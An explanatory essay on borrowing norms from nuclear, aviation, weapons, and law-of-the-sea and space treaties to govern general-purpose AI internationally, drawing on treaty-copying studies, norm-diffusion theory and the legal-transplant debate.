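# Borrowing norms from other treaty regimes to govern general-purpose AI

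## What does it mean to move a norm from one treaty regime to another?

International law has no comprehensive treaty on artificial intelligence, and many proposals for one borrow from treaties on other subjects. Diplomats, lawyers and AI companies have suggested taking inspections from the nuclear treaties, certification from civil aviation, and limits on conduct from the law of war. Each proposal would borrow a norm, meaning a shared standard of proper conduct for states or other actors, whether or not it has legal force. A norm transplant is the deliberate use of a norm, or of the institution that implements it, from one treaty regime (the source regime) in another (the receiving regime).

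### Treaties, custom and promises

Under the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a treaty is a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever its title, so a "convention", "protocol" or "statute" can be a treaty. A state usually joins by ratifying, the formal act that establishes its consent to be bound, and in many countries the government needs parliament's approval first. Under Article 34 (United Nations Treaty Series, 1980), a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for an outside state "without its consent".

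A state's consent to a norm in one treaty does not carry over to another. A state that has let nuclear inspectors into its reactors, for example, has not by doing so agreed to AI inspections. If negotiators copy the inspection rule into an AI treaty, that state can decline to join, and no world legislature can outvote it.

Customary international law is the other main source of binding rules. It forms when states generally behave in a certain way because they believe the law requires it. It binds even states that have signed no treaty on the matter, though a state that objected consistently from the start is usually exempt. A treaty rule can also become custom, and Article 38 of the Vienna Convention leaves room for this. Custom looks like a slow route for AI because states have so far had little common practice from which it could form.

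Much of what states have agreed about AI takes the form of declarations, recommendations and principles rather than treaties or custom. Governments endorse these without taking on a legal duty, and lawyers often call them soft law. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) counts guidelines, ethical principles and codes of conduct as soft law. The Delhi Declaration, from the February 2026 AI Impact Summit in India, is also soft law, since it refers to "voluntary" and "non-binding" frameworks, according to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*.

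A treaty regime is a treaty or group of treaties on one subject, together with the institutions, practices and habits of interpretation that have grown up around it. The nuclear non-proliferation regime, for example, includes the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the inspection agreements between the agency and individual states, and several decades of argument over what those agreements allow. A clause copied into another regime loses most of this context. International law is a collection of such regimes with no common legislature or supreme court above them, a condition lawyers call fragmentation.

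Treaties also bind states, but companies build most advanced AI. A treaty normally reaches a company only when a government turns it into national law, through a statute, a licence condition or a regulator's order. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, relied on this when it adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence on 17 May 2024. A framework convention sets general duties and creates a forum, leaving specific duties for later. As an essay from Chatham House, the London policy institute, explains, parties to this one must address risks from both public and private actors, but each may do so through its own legal system. So a norm meant to change what an AI developer does must be adopted first in the new regime and then in the law of the country where the developer works.

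### The five things that can move

Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (22 May 2023) that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for the most powerful AI systems. The UN Secretary-General and the Pope were among those who supported something similar that year, and Altman repeated the call in New Delhi on 19 February 2026, as reported in Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI's Altman Says World 'Urgently' Needs AI Regulation* (2026). But people who ask for an "IAEA for AI" are often asking for different things, because a transplant can carry any of five layers: a phrase, a rule, a principle, an institution, or the bargain that made states accept the other four.

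The phrase is the easiest to move. It brings associations with it (a grave danger, neutral inspectors, great powers that cooperated) and commits nobody to anything. Its meaning can also change while its wording stays the same. In 2023 the OpenAI text described an authority with power to inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. In New Delhi Altman spoke of "international coordination" and of an ability to respond rapidly to changing circumstances, which an office without inspectors might be able to provide.

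A rule tells particular actors what they must do. In the nuclear regime, states without nuclear weapons must not acquire them, and must accept safeguards, the accounting and inspection that check whether nuclear material has gone into weapons. Under the OpenAI version, any AI project above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute (the computing power used to train or run AI), must submit to an international authority. Moving the rule means rewriting it, because somebody has to decide what takes the place of a kilogram of uranium.

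The rules rest on a principle, a more general standard that explains them and guides their interpretation. Article II of the agency's founding treaty, the *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1957), requires the agency to spread the benefits of atomic energy around the world and to ensure, so far as it can, that its assistance does not further "any military purpose". Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, calls this the "dual mandate". *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) applies it to AI almost word for word, but replaces the military purpose with AI "developed or deployed in an unsafe or insecure manner". This changes the dividing line from peaceful versus military use to safe versus unsafe use, so an army with a well-tested, well-guarded model would be on the permitted side.

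An institution is a body with staff, a budget and powers. Belfield gives the proposed agency the three tasks of the IAEA: writing safeguard standards, monitoring and inspecting, and promoting research and access. An institution and a set of rules can be created separately. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) distinguishes the NPT, which contains the commitments, from the IAEA, which verifies them. The IAEA dates from 1957, eleven years before the NPT. A government could therefore support an AI agency and oppose an NPT for AI, or the reverse, without contradicting itself.

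The bargain is the reason states agreed to the treaty. Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons gave up the right to build them and accepted inspection in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament. Belfield's equivalent is access to chips, under a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would let only countries complying with the agency's safeguards import the most advanced ones. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes another proposal, a new "Grand Bargain" that would start with talks between the United States and China and produce a first version of the agency by 2028. The bargain is the layer most easily left out. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, for example, list the powers an inspector would need but name no benefit for a country that accepts inspection.

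Applying an old rule to a new object within its own regime is different from moving it to another regime. Tallberg and colleagues give the example of reinterpreting the law of war's existing principles to cover weapons that choose targets autonomously, without changing the legal source. They also mention the 1968 road traffic convention, which states amended in 2015 to deal with automated driving. In both cases the norm stays in its original regime. A transplant would instead apply the law of war's principles to a hiring tool, or send nuclear-style inspectors into a commercial data centre.

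### Why general-purpose AI is an awkward receiver

General-purpose AI means models that can do many kinds of task and that companies can build into many products, civilian or military. One model can summarise patients' notes in a hospital, write code for a software firm and sort intelligence reports for an army. Treaties already cover dual-use items, which have both civilian and military or otherwise harmful uses. Uranium is the standard example, but turning reactor fuel into a bomb takes further physical steps, which leave evidence that inspectors can find. With a model, the difference between civilian and military use may lie only in the instructions it receives. Hardware poses a similar problem. At the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres warned about powerful chips designed for civilian use ending up on the battlefield,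 according to the UN News report in allAfrica's *From Ai to 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

The Chatham House essay compares AI to the internal combustion engine. Countries regulate the machines that engines drive, the people who operate them, the fuel and the roads, and none has a single "engine law". These rules are far more uniform across borders for aircraft than for cars. On this view, a norm for "AI" as such may have the wrong target, and it is better to govern its uses. The essay acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, partly because nobody can copy an engine at will and send it abroad in seconds.

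Anyone who has a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, can copy them, because they are computer files. A copy works as well as the original, and once a developer has published the weights or a thief has taken them, there is no practical way to recall every copy. Treaties on weapons and materials, by contrast, mostly assume that what they control is scarce and has a location.

Belfield's reasonable answer to this is to look at how the model is made instead. Training the largest models takes enormous data centres and specialised chips, and Belfield estimates that international rules could concentrate on the five to ten biggest companies. Many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three firms, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control. AI may therefore be easier to monitor than uranium during training, but much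 harder once it is finished. The argument depends on computing power continuing to drive progress, and Belfield accepts that large gains in algorithms, or in training spread over many sites, would weaken it. It also covers only the largest models, which leaves out most of what people do with AI.

Although few companies develop general-purpose AI, their work can fall under more than one jurisdiction. Tallberg and colleagues point out that multinational firms develop AI in several countries at once, so one government's implementing law covers only part of the process.

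Another difficulty is that a rule often has to apply before anyone knows the properties it would need to mention. The drafters of a chemical weapons ban knew broadly what nerve gas did, but developers and governments frequently learn what an AI model can do only after training or releasing it. Regulators have therefore used the amount of compute as a stand-in, with 10<sup>26</sup> operations as a common threshold for extra scrutiny.

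### Why borrow at all

Drafting new norms from scratch can take years. The Council of Europe set up its first AI committee in 2019 and adopted its convention in 2024, and that text leaves most of the detail to later rules and national law. *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (Euronews, 24 November 2026) reports that Guterres has asked for a global framework for managing AI risks within a year. Negotiators on that schedule will turn to clauses that already exist.

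Existing clauses have other advantages. Officials and courts have worked on the wording for years, so a foreign ministry's lawyers can tell a minister roughly what signing would commit the country to. A government that has already accepted a principle in one setting will find it awkward to reject it in another. Borrowing also draws on experience. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) argue that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Both have seen such systems operate, Mary Robinson as president of Ireland and Ahmet Üzümcü as head of the organisation that polices the ban on chemical weapons.

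Politics also limits which layers can move. After the Delhi summit, Brookings described the US administration as rejecting binding international rules and new governance bodies but possibly open to voluntary cooperation. A voluntary declaration can easily include a phrase or a principle, but it cannot make inspection compulsory.

A norm shaped by one problem may not suit another. It may apply to the wrong people or have no clear application. For example, a duty to tell fighters from civilians has no clear meaning in a hospital's billing department. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) records that many writers on nuclear comparisons think it would be a mistake to copy any single institution whole. The Council of Europe faced a similar problem in its own negotiations. Some European governments and campaigners hoped to export their approach to regulating companies, which rests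 on the European Convention on Human Rights and its court in Strasbourg. According to the Chatham House essay, they had to accept that countries outside that system would not adopt its logic. The global text included the principles but left each party to decide how to carry them out. That probably won signatures, but it also means the same sentence can require rather different things in different countries.

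### Weapons norms and civilian norms

The norms proposed for borrowing come from two areas. The first is the control of weapons and war, which includes the nuclear treaties, the bans on chemical and biological weapons, and the law of war. In September 2026 a candidate to lead the UN called for AI regulation akin to that of nuclear weapons (Digital Journal, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, 2026). The second area is civilian. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* lists the International Civil Aviation Organization, the climate science panel and financial standard-setters among the models scholars have used, and *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) adds the World Health Organization's rules on reporting epidemics and the dispute procedures of world trade law.

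Weapons norms aim to prevent a use that states don't want, and they rely on prohibition and checking for cheating. Civilian norms govern activities that nearly everyone wants more of, such as flying, and try to keep them safe through shared standards and accident reporting. The two strands sometimes overlap, and the IAEA, with its dual mandate, belongs to both.

Norms from weapons treaties and from civilian treaties are both hard to apply to general-purpose AI. Most of its use is ordinary civilian work, so a weapons norm has to pick out the dangerous uses among millions of harmless conversations. A civilian norm fits that work better but tends not to cover military use. The main treaty on international civil aviation, for example, does not apply to military aircraft, and military uses of AI are harder to tell from civilian ones than a military aircraft is from an airliner.

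## How do norms travel between regimes, and what happens to them on the way?

Norms mostly move between treaties in one of two ways. Officials drafting a new agreement copy wording from an old one, or campaigners and governments persuade other governments that a principle they already accept also covers something new. Software can measure how much text was copied, but a principle spread by persuasion may appear in the new treaty in completely different words.

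### Copying the wording

The trade agreement that Canada and Peru signed in 2008 included annexes listing which Colombian government purchases it covered. Canada was also negotiating an agreement with Colombia, which it signed a week later, so someone probably pasted from the wrong file. Allee and Elsig's *Are the Contents of International Treaties Copied-and-Pasted?* (2015), a study of how often negotiators copy treaty text, opens with this mistake.

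Allee and Elsig collected 211 English-language preferential trade agreements from 1954 to 2009, treaties in which two sides lower their trade barriers to each other. They used software to compare each agreement with those from the same or earlier years, making 22,351 comparisons, and counted a match wherever five or more consecutive words appeared in both texts. For each agreement, they recorded how much of its text also appeared in the earlier or same-year agreement it overlapped with most. The median was 69 per cent, and the most common range was 85 to 89 per cent. Albania's 2003 agreements with Bosnia and Herzegovina and with Moldova were 99 per cent the same. Stricter and looser definitions of a match changed the average overlap by 10 per cent or less.

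The article they published four years later covers several hundred agreements. According to its abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Are the Contents of International Treaties Copied and Pasted?* (2019), at least one hundred take 80 per cent or more of their contents from a single earlier treaty, and many take 95 per cent or more. The weakest and the strongest governments copy most. Governments with little negotiating capacity rely on existing templates, and powerful ones reuse the same text to spread the rules they prefer.

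In nearly all of the heaviest cases of copying in the 2015 data, a country or bloc reused one of its own earlier treaties. The European Free Trade Association, a group of countries outside the EU, signed almost identical agreements with Estonia and Latvia in 1995. Allee and Elsig could not determine from the texts alone whether the association had imposed its template or whether everyone involved found it convenient.

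Peacock, Milewicz and Snidal, in *Boilerplate in International Trade Agreements*, tried to separate those two explanations. They took 348 English-language agreements from 1989 to 2009 and looked only at the clauses on labour rights, which 135 of them had, and on the environment, which 107 had. They broke each clause into every possible sequence of five consecutive words and counted how often each sequence occurred. If A<sub>i</sub> and B<sub>i</sub> are the counts of sequence i in two clauses, the similarity of the clauses is

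ΣA<sub>i</sub>B<sub>i</sub> / (√ΣA<sub>i</sub>² × √ΣB<sub>i</sub>²)

which is 1 for identical texts and 0 for texts with no sequence in common. A single changed word can break five sequences, so near-copies score well below 1. Two American labour clauses, one from an agreement with Jordan and one from an agreement with Central America and the Dominican Republic, differ by only a few words and score 0.65. Peacock and colleagues treated any pair that scored 0.50 or more as sharing boilerplate, meaning standard wording, and used a statistical model of networks to find out what such pairs had in common.

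Two agreements with no member in common were about 80 per cent less likely to share labour wording, and 88 per cent less likely to share environmental wording. Clauses already in many treaties were more likely to be copied again. Having a rich country in both agreements made no significant difference, and Peacock and colleagues conclude that governments copy mainly to save effort and avoid uncertainty. This seems to conflict with Allee and Elsig's finding about powerful states. Both may be right, as Peacock and colleagues suggest, because the labour and environmental clauses are mostly vague, and a powerful government has little reason to fight over a clause that demands little.

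Treaties still differ despite all this copying. Across the full texts in the same study, the average similarity score for a state's agreements was 0.12, while the fifteen American agreements averaged 0.45. Negotiators seem to produce groups of similar treaties, each based on some government's earlier work, with little in common between the groups.

An international body can also publish a model text and hope that governments use it, as a future AI agency might. *Main Act or Side Show?* (Alschner, Elsig and Wüthrich, 2022) found that governments use such texts very unevenly. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published a model tax treaty in 1963 and a draft convention on protecting foreign property in 1967. Bilateral tax treaties take about 70 per cent of their text from the tax model. Investment treaties are on average less than 40 per cent similar to the models that the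 OECD and five other institutions offered, and no government copied one whole. But key protections from the 1967 draft reappear in hundreds of investment treaties, and several negotiators copied word for word some clauses on investors' responsibilities that a non-governmental institute first wrote in 2006. Governments might similarly ignore most of a model AI treaty and copy two or three paragraphs.

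All of this copying happens within one field, so it is only indirect evidence about borrowing between fields. Trade agreements all deal with tariffs, customs offices and importers, and the parties all exchange access to each other's markets. A clause can move from Canada's agreement with Colombia to its agreement with Peru and keep its meaning, because little changes except the name of the country. If negotiators moved a clause from a nuclear treaty into an AI treaty, the thing being regulated, the people with duties and the reasons for signing would all change at once. The trade studies give good grounds to expect drafters of an AI treaty to reuse existing wording, since trade negotiators do so even when talks last for years, but they don't show whether that wording would work. Text-matching also misses norms that drafters borrow but reword.

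The labour clauses in trade agreements come closer to a transfer of norms between regimes. Trade negotiators took the standards from the International Labour Organization, a UN agency with its own conventions and complaint procedures, but the standards arrived in a weak form. In their 2000 agreement, the United States and Jordan "shall strive to ensure" that domestic law protects certain labour rights, but they don't promise to protect them. A government that wants to look responsible can accept such wording while taking on almost no obligation, and drafters who import human rights or labour language into an AI treaty will probably be tempted to weaken it in the same way.

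### Persuading other governments

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) describes how a norm spreads by persuasion. It starts with people who care about it, called norm entrepreneurs, and an organisation they can work from. For example, Henry Dunant, a Geneva banker, was at the battle of Solferino in 1859 and helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promoted a treaty protecting wounded soldiers and medical staff. Dunant and his colleagues had to persuade military commanders not to treat captured doctors as spoils of war.

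If the entrepreneurs win over a critical mass of governments, a "norm cascade" follows. Other governments join quickly, often without pressure from their own citizens, because they want international approval, want to belong with countries they regard as peers, or have leaders who care about their own standing. In the end a norm may become so familiar that nobody argues about it, as with women's right to vote.

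Finnemore and Sikkink suggest, as a tentative hypothesis, that a norm rarely reaches its tipping point before about a third of the world's states have adopted it. Women's suffrage took from 1848 to 1930 to reach twenty states, roughly a third of those that existed then, and some 48 more adopted it over the next twenty years. About 60 governments, also close to a third, supported a ban on anti-personnel landmines by May 1997, and 122 signed the treaty that December. These are only two cases, both successful, and researchers identified the tipping points afterwards. Many campaigns never reach the threshold, including the international temperance movement, which many of the suffrage organisers also ran.

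Which states adopt a norm early matters as well as how many do. A "critical state" is one without which the norm cannot achieve its purpose. France and Britain both produced landmines, so their decision in mid-1997 to support the ban mattered more than support from a country that had never made or laid one. By the same reasoning, 65 governments with no large AI developers could agree on a norm for training advanced models and change very little unless the United States and China joined them.

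In the same article, Finnemore and Sikkink identify norms by the excuses governments make as well as by how they behave. The United States refused to sign the mine ban but felt obliged to explain why it needed mines in Korea, an explanation that would have been unnecessary if no norm had existed. One sign that a borrowed norm has taken hold in AI would be a government feeling that it must justify deploying a model without testing it.

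### Grafting a new ban onto an old one

Campaigners do better when they can attach a new demand to something people already accept. Finnemore and Sikkink give the example of female genital mutilation. Its opponents made little progress while people called the practice "female circumcision", since many societies see nothing wrong with male circumcision. The name "female genital mutilation" connected it to violence against women.

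The political scientist Richard Price called this technique grafting in *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998), a study of the campaign against landmines. Governments already had a treaty restricting how armies used mines, and they tightened it in 1996, but campaigners wanted a ban. They argued that mines break the law of war's rule that armies must distinguish civilians from combatants, because a mine is set off by whoever steps on it, even a child ten years after the war. They also likened mines to chemical weapons, which most governments already considered unacceptable. Then they demanded that defence ministries justify mines in public, which shifted the burden of proof onto those who wanted to keep them. The preamble to the 1997 treaty bases the ban partly on the rule about distinguishing civilians from combatants and on the older prohibition of weapons that cause unnecessary suffering.

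Finnemore and Sikkink, citing Price's previous work, report that the taboo on chemical weapons had itself gained strength from an association with poison, which earlier rules of war prohibited. According to MAG, a charity that clears mines, the mine ban in turn inspired the 2008 convention on cluster munitions, which are bombs and shells that scatter smaller explosives. So a norm can pass through several weapons treaties in a row, as long as each new weapon resembles the last one closely enough for the comparison to persuade people.

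How far this would work for AI depends on why the mine campaign succeeded. One view, which Finnemore and Sikkink take from Sikkink's work with Margaret Keck, is that a norm travels well when it protects vulnerable people from bodily harm and the chain from cause to injury is short. Mines fit this description. With a general-purpose model, the chain usually runs through a developer, a company that builds a product, a user and perhaps another piece of software before anyone gets hurt. Price is more sceptical that intrinsic features explain a norm's success, and points out that chemical weapons are not obviously crueller than weapons that remain legal. On that account, skilful campaigning can stigmatise almost anything. The first view seems more plausible for most everyday AI, where even skilful campaigners would struggle to produce a photograph as effective as one of a child who has lost a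 leg. They would have less difficulty with weapons that select their own targets.

Governments can also abandon a norm after adopting it. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, announced they would leave the mine ban. Poland's withdrawal, the last of the five, took effect on 20 February 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Ukraine describes the treaty as "suspended" during the war, although the UN, Canada and legal experts say the text does not provide for suspension. Overton (2026), in *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines*, warns that the purchase could reverse decades of humanitarian progress.

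*Från umbärlig till nödvändig?* ("From dispensable to necessary?"), a study by Sweden's defence research agency, FOI, attributes Finland's change of mind mainly to new Finnish assessments of Russian strategy and tactics, drawn from the war in Ukraine. It also lists political shifts in Finland and the United States, and Finland's demography and economy. None of these factors concerns whether mines hurt civilians. The campaigners' argument was as good in 2025 as in 1997, but Finland no longer felt safe enough to act on it, and Russia had never joined the treaty. A government could likewise abandon an AI norm that rests on moral comparison alone if it came to believe that a rival was ignoring it.

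### Reshaping the norm on arrival

Acharya's *How Ideas Spread* argues that local officials and thinkers usually rebuild a foreign norm to fit what they already believe, rather than simply accepting or rejecting it. Acharya calls this process localisation. The paper compares two norms that reached ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, in the 1990s. One was "common security", a European Cold War idea that rivals should seek safety together through permanent institutions. Regional think tanks turned it into a looser "cooperative security", built on consultation and consensus, and ASEAN governments used it to set up a regular security forum in 1994. The other was a proposal that members should comment on each other's domestic affairs when these caused trouble across borders. It conflicted with the association's rule against interference, nobody found a version that fitted, and the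 governments mostly rejected it.

Acharya argues that a norm succeeds when local people have room to adapt it and the adapted version strengthens something they already value. *Explaining the Similarity of Regional Organizations*, a working paper, finds in its data that regional organisations have not become more alike overall, although earlier research had shown them copying particular organs and policies from each other. Localisation may also help to explain why this copying has not made them more alike.

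The Council of Europe's AI convention allows localisation by leaving implementation to each party. Acharya would probably say that norms normally have to be adapted in this way to be accepted, but a duty that every government has reshaped to suit itself is hard to inspect. An agency that counts something, such as nuclear material or computer chips, needs the same definition in every country, so its rules can allow much less local adaptation than a statement of principles can.

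### Is a borrowed rule still the same rule?

Comparative lawyers have argued since the 1970s about whether any part of a rule stays the same when it moves between legal systems. Most of their examples are laws that one country borrowed from another, but the arguments apply fairly well to treaties.

The legal historian Alan Watson popularised the transplant metaphor in *Legal Transplants* (1974). He argued that borrowing is the main source of legal change and that rules move easily, even between societies with little in common. For example, much of continental Europe adopted Roman private law many centuries after Rome fell, and applied it in economies very different from Rome's. This should have failed if rules depended closely on the society that made them.

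In the same year Otto Kahn-Freund, a labour lawyer who had left Nazi Germany for Britain, published *On Uses and Misuses of Comparative Law*. It compares some rules to a carburettor, which a mechanic can move from one car to another, and others to a kidney, which the new body may reject. Rejection is mainly political, caused by a different distribution of power and different organised interests in the receiving country. Britain's Industrial Relations Act of 1971 borrowed several ideas from American labour law. British unions had their own traditions and did not want courts involved in bargaining, so most refused to cooperate, and Parliament repealed the act in 1974.

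Watson replied two years later that a law reformer needs only a good idea from abroad, and can use it without detailed knowledge of the foreign country's politics. The reply has some force when the borrower wants inspiration, but less when the borrower wants a working institution, because an institution needs people to cooperate with it, and Kahn-Freund was asking whether they will.

In *The Impossibility of 'Legal Transplants'* (1997), Pierre Legrand argued that rules cannot be transplanted, because a rule consists of words together with the meaning a legal culture gives them, and that meaning cannot travel. At best, the receivers get "a meaningless form of words", from which they make a rule of their own. Watson replied that the 1974 book had already made this point, since it compared a transplanted rule to an organ that goes on growing in its new body. Legrand's standard also seems too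 strict. Meanings change within a single country too, so by the same test an English statute from 1850 would no longer be the same rule today. If nothing ever counts as a transplant, the concept cannot separate the borrowings that worked from those that failed. Legrand does, however, identify a real risk for anyone who copies treaty text and assumes that the old interpretation comes with it. The phrase "something like an IAEA", for example, already means less than it did in 2023.

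Gunther Teubner's *Legal Irritants* (1998) is probably the most useful contribution for treaty-makers. A 1993 European directive on unfair terms in consumer contracts had brought the German idea of "good faith" into English law, which had no such general principle. Teubner predicted that the idea would act as an irritant in English law, neither absorbed nor rejected. Lawyers would have to rethink neighbouring rules, the idea's own meaning would change as they did so, and the result would be neither German nor traditionally English. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, partly bore this out in 2001, when Lord Bingham read the requirement as one of "fair and open dealing" and linked it to older English ideas. Teubner also thought that the outcome depends on how tightly a rule is tied to other social arrangements, and that technical rules with few ties move more easily, which is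 close to Kahn-Freund's carburettor.

A norm that moves between treaties, unlike one that moves between countries, often stays among many of the same governments, so the national cultures that worried Legrand may not change at all, but the professions that interpret the norm do. Diplomats and nuclear engineers have spent decades interpreting safeguards agreements, while competition lawyers, software engineers and data protection officials would interpret most rules on AI. The two groups could understand a word such as "material", "facility" or "use" quite differently, even if they worked for the same government. Courts can carry an interpretation from one treaty to another, but only where they have jurisdiction.

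### Where analogy stops helping

Borrowing usually starts from the analogy that a new thing is like an old one, so the old rule should apply. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy* (2018), by the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, examines how well this works for weapons that select and attack targets without a person choosing each one. Crootof accepts that analogies make an unfamiliar technology easier to understand and let lawyers extend existing law to it, so that some law always covers it.

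Crootof then considers four comparisons for autonomous systems. Treating the system as a weapon brings in existing rules about testing it and about the person who fires it, but understates its capacity to act in ways nobody chose. Treating it as a combatant lets lawyers ask whether it obeyed orders, but exaggerates its independence and suggests that a machine could bear blame. Comparisons to child soldiers and animals in war fall between these two, and Crootof finds that they also overstate how far the system decides for itself. All four suggest a single physical object, when the system may be software spread across many devices. Crootof concludes that lawyers cannot simply apply rules made for other things to these systems, and that states need to write additional law.

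A defender of analogy could answer that lawyers don't need a perfect match, only a shared feature that the rule depends on, and that they can use different analogies for different questions, treating an AI system as a weapon when they ask about testing and as something else when they ask about responsibility. This is a fair reply, and much of the law develops this way. But it means that anyone who wants to treat AI "like nuclear weapons" or "like aircraft" has to name the shared feature and show that the borrowed rule depends on it. Catastrophic potential alone isn't enough to justify borrowing nuclear inspection rules, because inspectors rely on uranium being scarce, physical and measurable.

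### Five questions for a borrowed norm

None of these writers sets out a test for moving norms from one treaty to another, but their arguments point to five questions to ask about a proposal.

1. Does the norm's purpose still make sense? Crootof's objection applies here. The mine ban exists to spare people who have no part in the fighting, and that purpose carried over easily to cluster munitions. A rule whose purpose depends on there being an enemy, a battlefield or a border needs a new justification before it can apply to office software.

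2. Can anyone identify and count its object? The mine ban covers a mine designed to go off when a person comes near or touches it, and governments can report how many they have destroyed. With a model, it isn't obvious whether a modified copy is a second object or the same one, or how to count a model that ten thousand people have downloaded.

3. Does the duty fall on those who act? Armies lay mines and governments command armies, so a promise by the government reaches the right people. An AI treaty would have to reach private developers too, and anyone who alters a published model.

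4. Is the original bargain on offer? Kahn-Freund's warning about power and interests matters most on this point. Governments sign because they get something, whether access to a market or confidence that their neighbours will hold back too. Finland decided that the mine ban was no longer worth keeping when its view of its neighbour changed.

5. Can anyone detect a breach? Mines leave craters and casualties, and the researchers of Landmine Monitor recorded a minimum of 6,929 deaths and injuries from mines and leftover explosives in 2025, as Global Rift reports. Outsiders would find it much harder to see that a company had skipped a safety test it had promised to run.

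A proposal has to satisfy more or fewer of these questions depending on which layer of the norm it borrows. A declaration that borrows only a principle mainly needs a purpose that still makes sense, and it can do some good even if nobody can count the regulated object or detect violations. An inspection system needs a good answer to every question, because inspectors can't do their job if they have nothing to count or no authority over the company that did the work. When the answer to a question is no, negotiators can sometimes create what is missing, as regulators have tried to do with compute thresholds.

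## What happened to concepts that moved between the sea, Antarctica and outer space?

No government has generally recognised sovereignty over the deep seabed, Antarctica or outer space. Seven states claim parts of Antarctica, but the 1959 Antarctic Treaty froze those claims. Diplomats negotiated the main treaties on all three areas in about 25 years, many of them at the UN, and took ideas from one to the next. These ideas moved between different regimes, unlike provisions copied from one trade agreement to another, and enough time has passed to see what became of them.

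### Common heritage of mankind

The Outer Space Treaty of January 1967 was the first general treaty on space. Under Article I, exploring and using space "shall be the province of all mankind", and under Article II no state may appropriate any part of it. That June, Aldo Cocca, an Argentine delegate, told the legal subcommittee of the UN's space committee that the treaty had given mankind a vast common property. In August Malta asked the UN to take up the seabed, and in November its ambassador, Arvid Pardo, proposed treating the seabed as the common heritage of mankind. Pardo feared that the few countries with the technology and capital to reach its minerals would take them all. Wolfrum (1983), in *The Principle of the Common Heritage of Mankind*, thought it hardly mattered whether Cocca or Pardo came first, since both drew on ideas already in circulation.

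Lawyers came to distinguish "province" from "heritage". Bird (2025), in *Can Space Resources and Common Heritage Be Successful Intertwined*, cites the space lawyer Joanne Gabrynowicz for the distinction: "province" describes activities, such as exploring, while "heritage" describes things, such as a lump of ore. Calling a thing common heritage raises the question of who may sell it and who gets the money. "Common heritage" had no settled content at first, and when someone objected to this in the UN's seabed committee in 1969, the reply was that "before their adoption, all legal concepts are devoid of legal content".

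The General Assembly supplied some of that content in Resolution 2749 of 1970, which declared the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, and its resources, to be the common heritage of mankind. Negotiators put this principle in Article 136 of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, and the resolution's ban on ownership in Article 137. Wolfrum found that the ban caused little argument, because the 1958 Convention on the High Seas already ruled out claims of sovereignty. Delegates disagreed until the last minute over how the seabed could be used and who would benefit. Hobe's *Common Heritage of Mankind* (1998) divides the principle into five elements (no appropriation, freedom of research, peaceful use, environmental protection and economic sharing) and calls economic sharing by far the most controversial.

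The 1982 convention created the International Seabed Authority to put sharing into practice. As Hobe describes the original terms, a company that wanted to mine had to propose an area large enough for two mines and hand one of them to the Authority, which could also mine for itself. The Authority could limit production and oblige miners to transfer their technology on commercial terms. The United States refused to sign, and most other industrial countries stayed out too.

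By late 1993 enough countries, nearly all developing, had ratified the convention for it to take effect a year later. The Authority would have had little to do without the countries that could pay for it or mine, so governments rewrote the terms in an agreement of July 1994. They dropped compulsory technology transfer and the production limits, let large investors and consumers of metals block decisions in the Authority's council, and required its mining arm to start with joint ventures. They did not change the sentence about common heritage. Most industrial countries then joined, but the United States still has not.

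The Authority has since issued about thirty exploration contracts. By mid-2025 it had not approved any commercial mining, so it had no mining profits to distribute and the economic element remains untested. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining licences under a 1980 American law. Wolfrum anticipated the legal argument for this in 1983, when he concluded that the common heritage principle alone does not forbid mining by countries outside the convention.

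### The same words on the Moon

Article 11 of the 1979 Moon Agreement calls the Moon and its natural resources the "common heritage of mankind". The agreement's economic terms were milder than those for the seabed. Hobe points out that it required no international authority, and that both developing countries and countries that had contributed to exploring the Moon would get special consideration when benefits were shared.

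Very few governments have joined the Moon Agreement. *Status of International Agreements relating to activities in outer space* (2025), from the UN's space office (UNOOSA), lists 17 parties at the start of 2025, against 116 for the Outer Space Treaty. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement governing the activities of States on the moon* also lists Colombia, which would make 18. The United States, Russia and China are not parties, and France and India have signed without ratifying. Saudi Arabia's withdrawal took effect in January 2024.

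The stricter version ended up with a functioning organisation and the milder one with so little, probably mainly because of what else each treaty offered. The Law of the Sea Convention gave coastal states economic zones of 200 nautical miles and naval powers secure passage through straits. It also barred reservations, so a government that wanted those things had to accept a seabed regime as well. The Moon Agreement offered the space powers almost nothing they lacked. The Outer Space Treaty already kept rivals from claiming the Moon, and it probably left the space powers free to use what they found there. France's delegate had asked during the 1966 talks whether "use" might include extracting minerals, but the question never got a clear answer.

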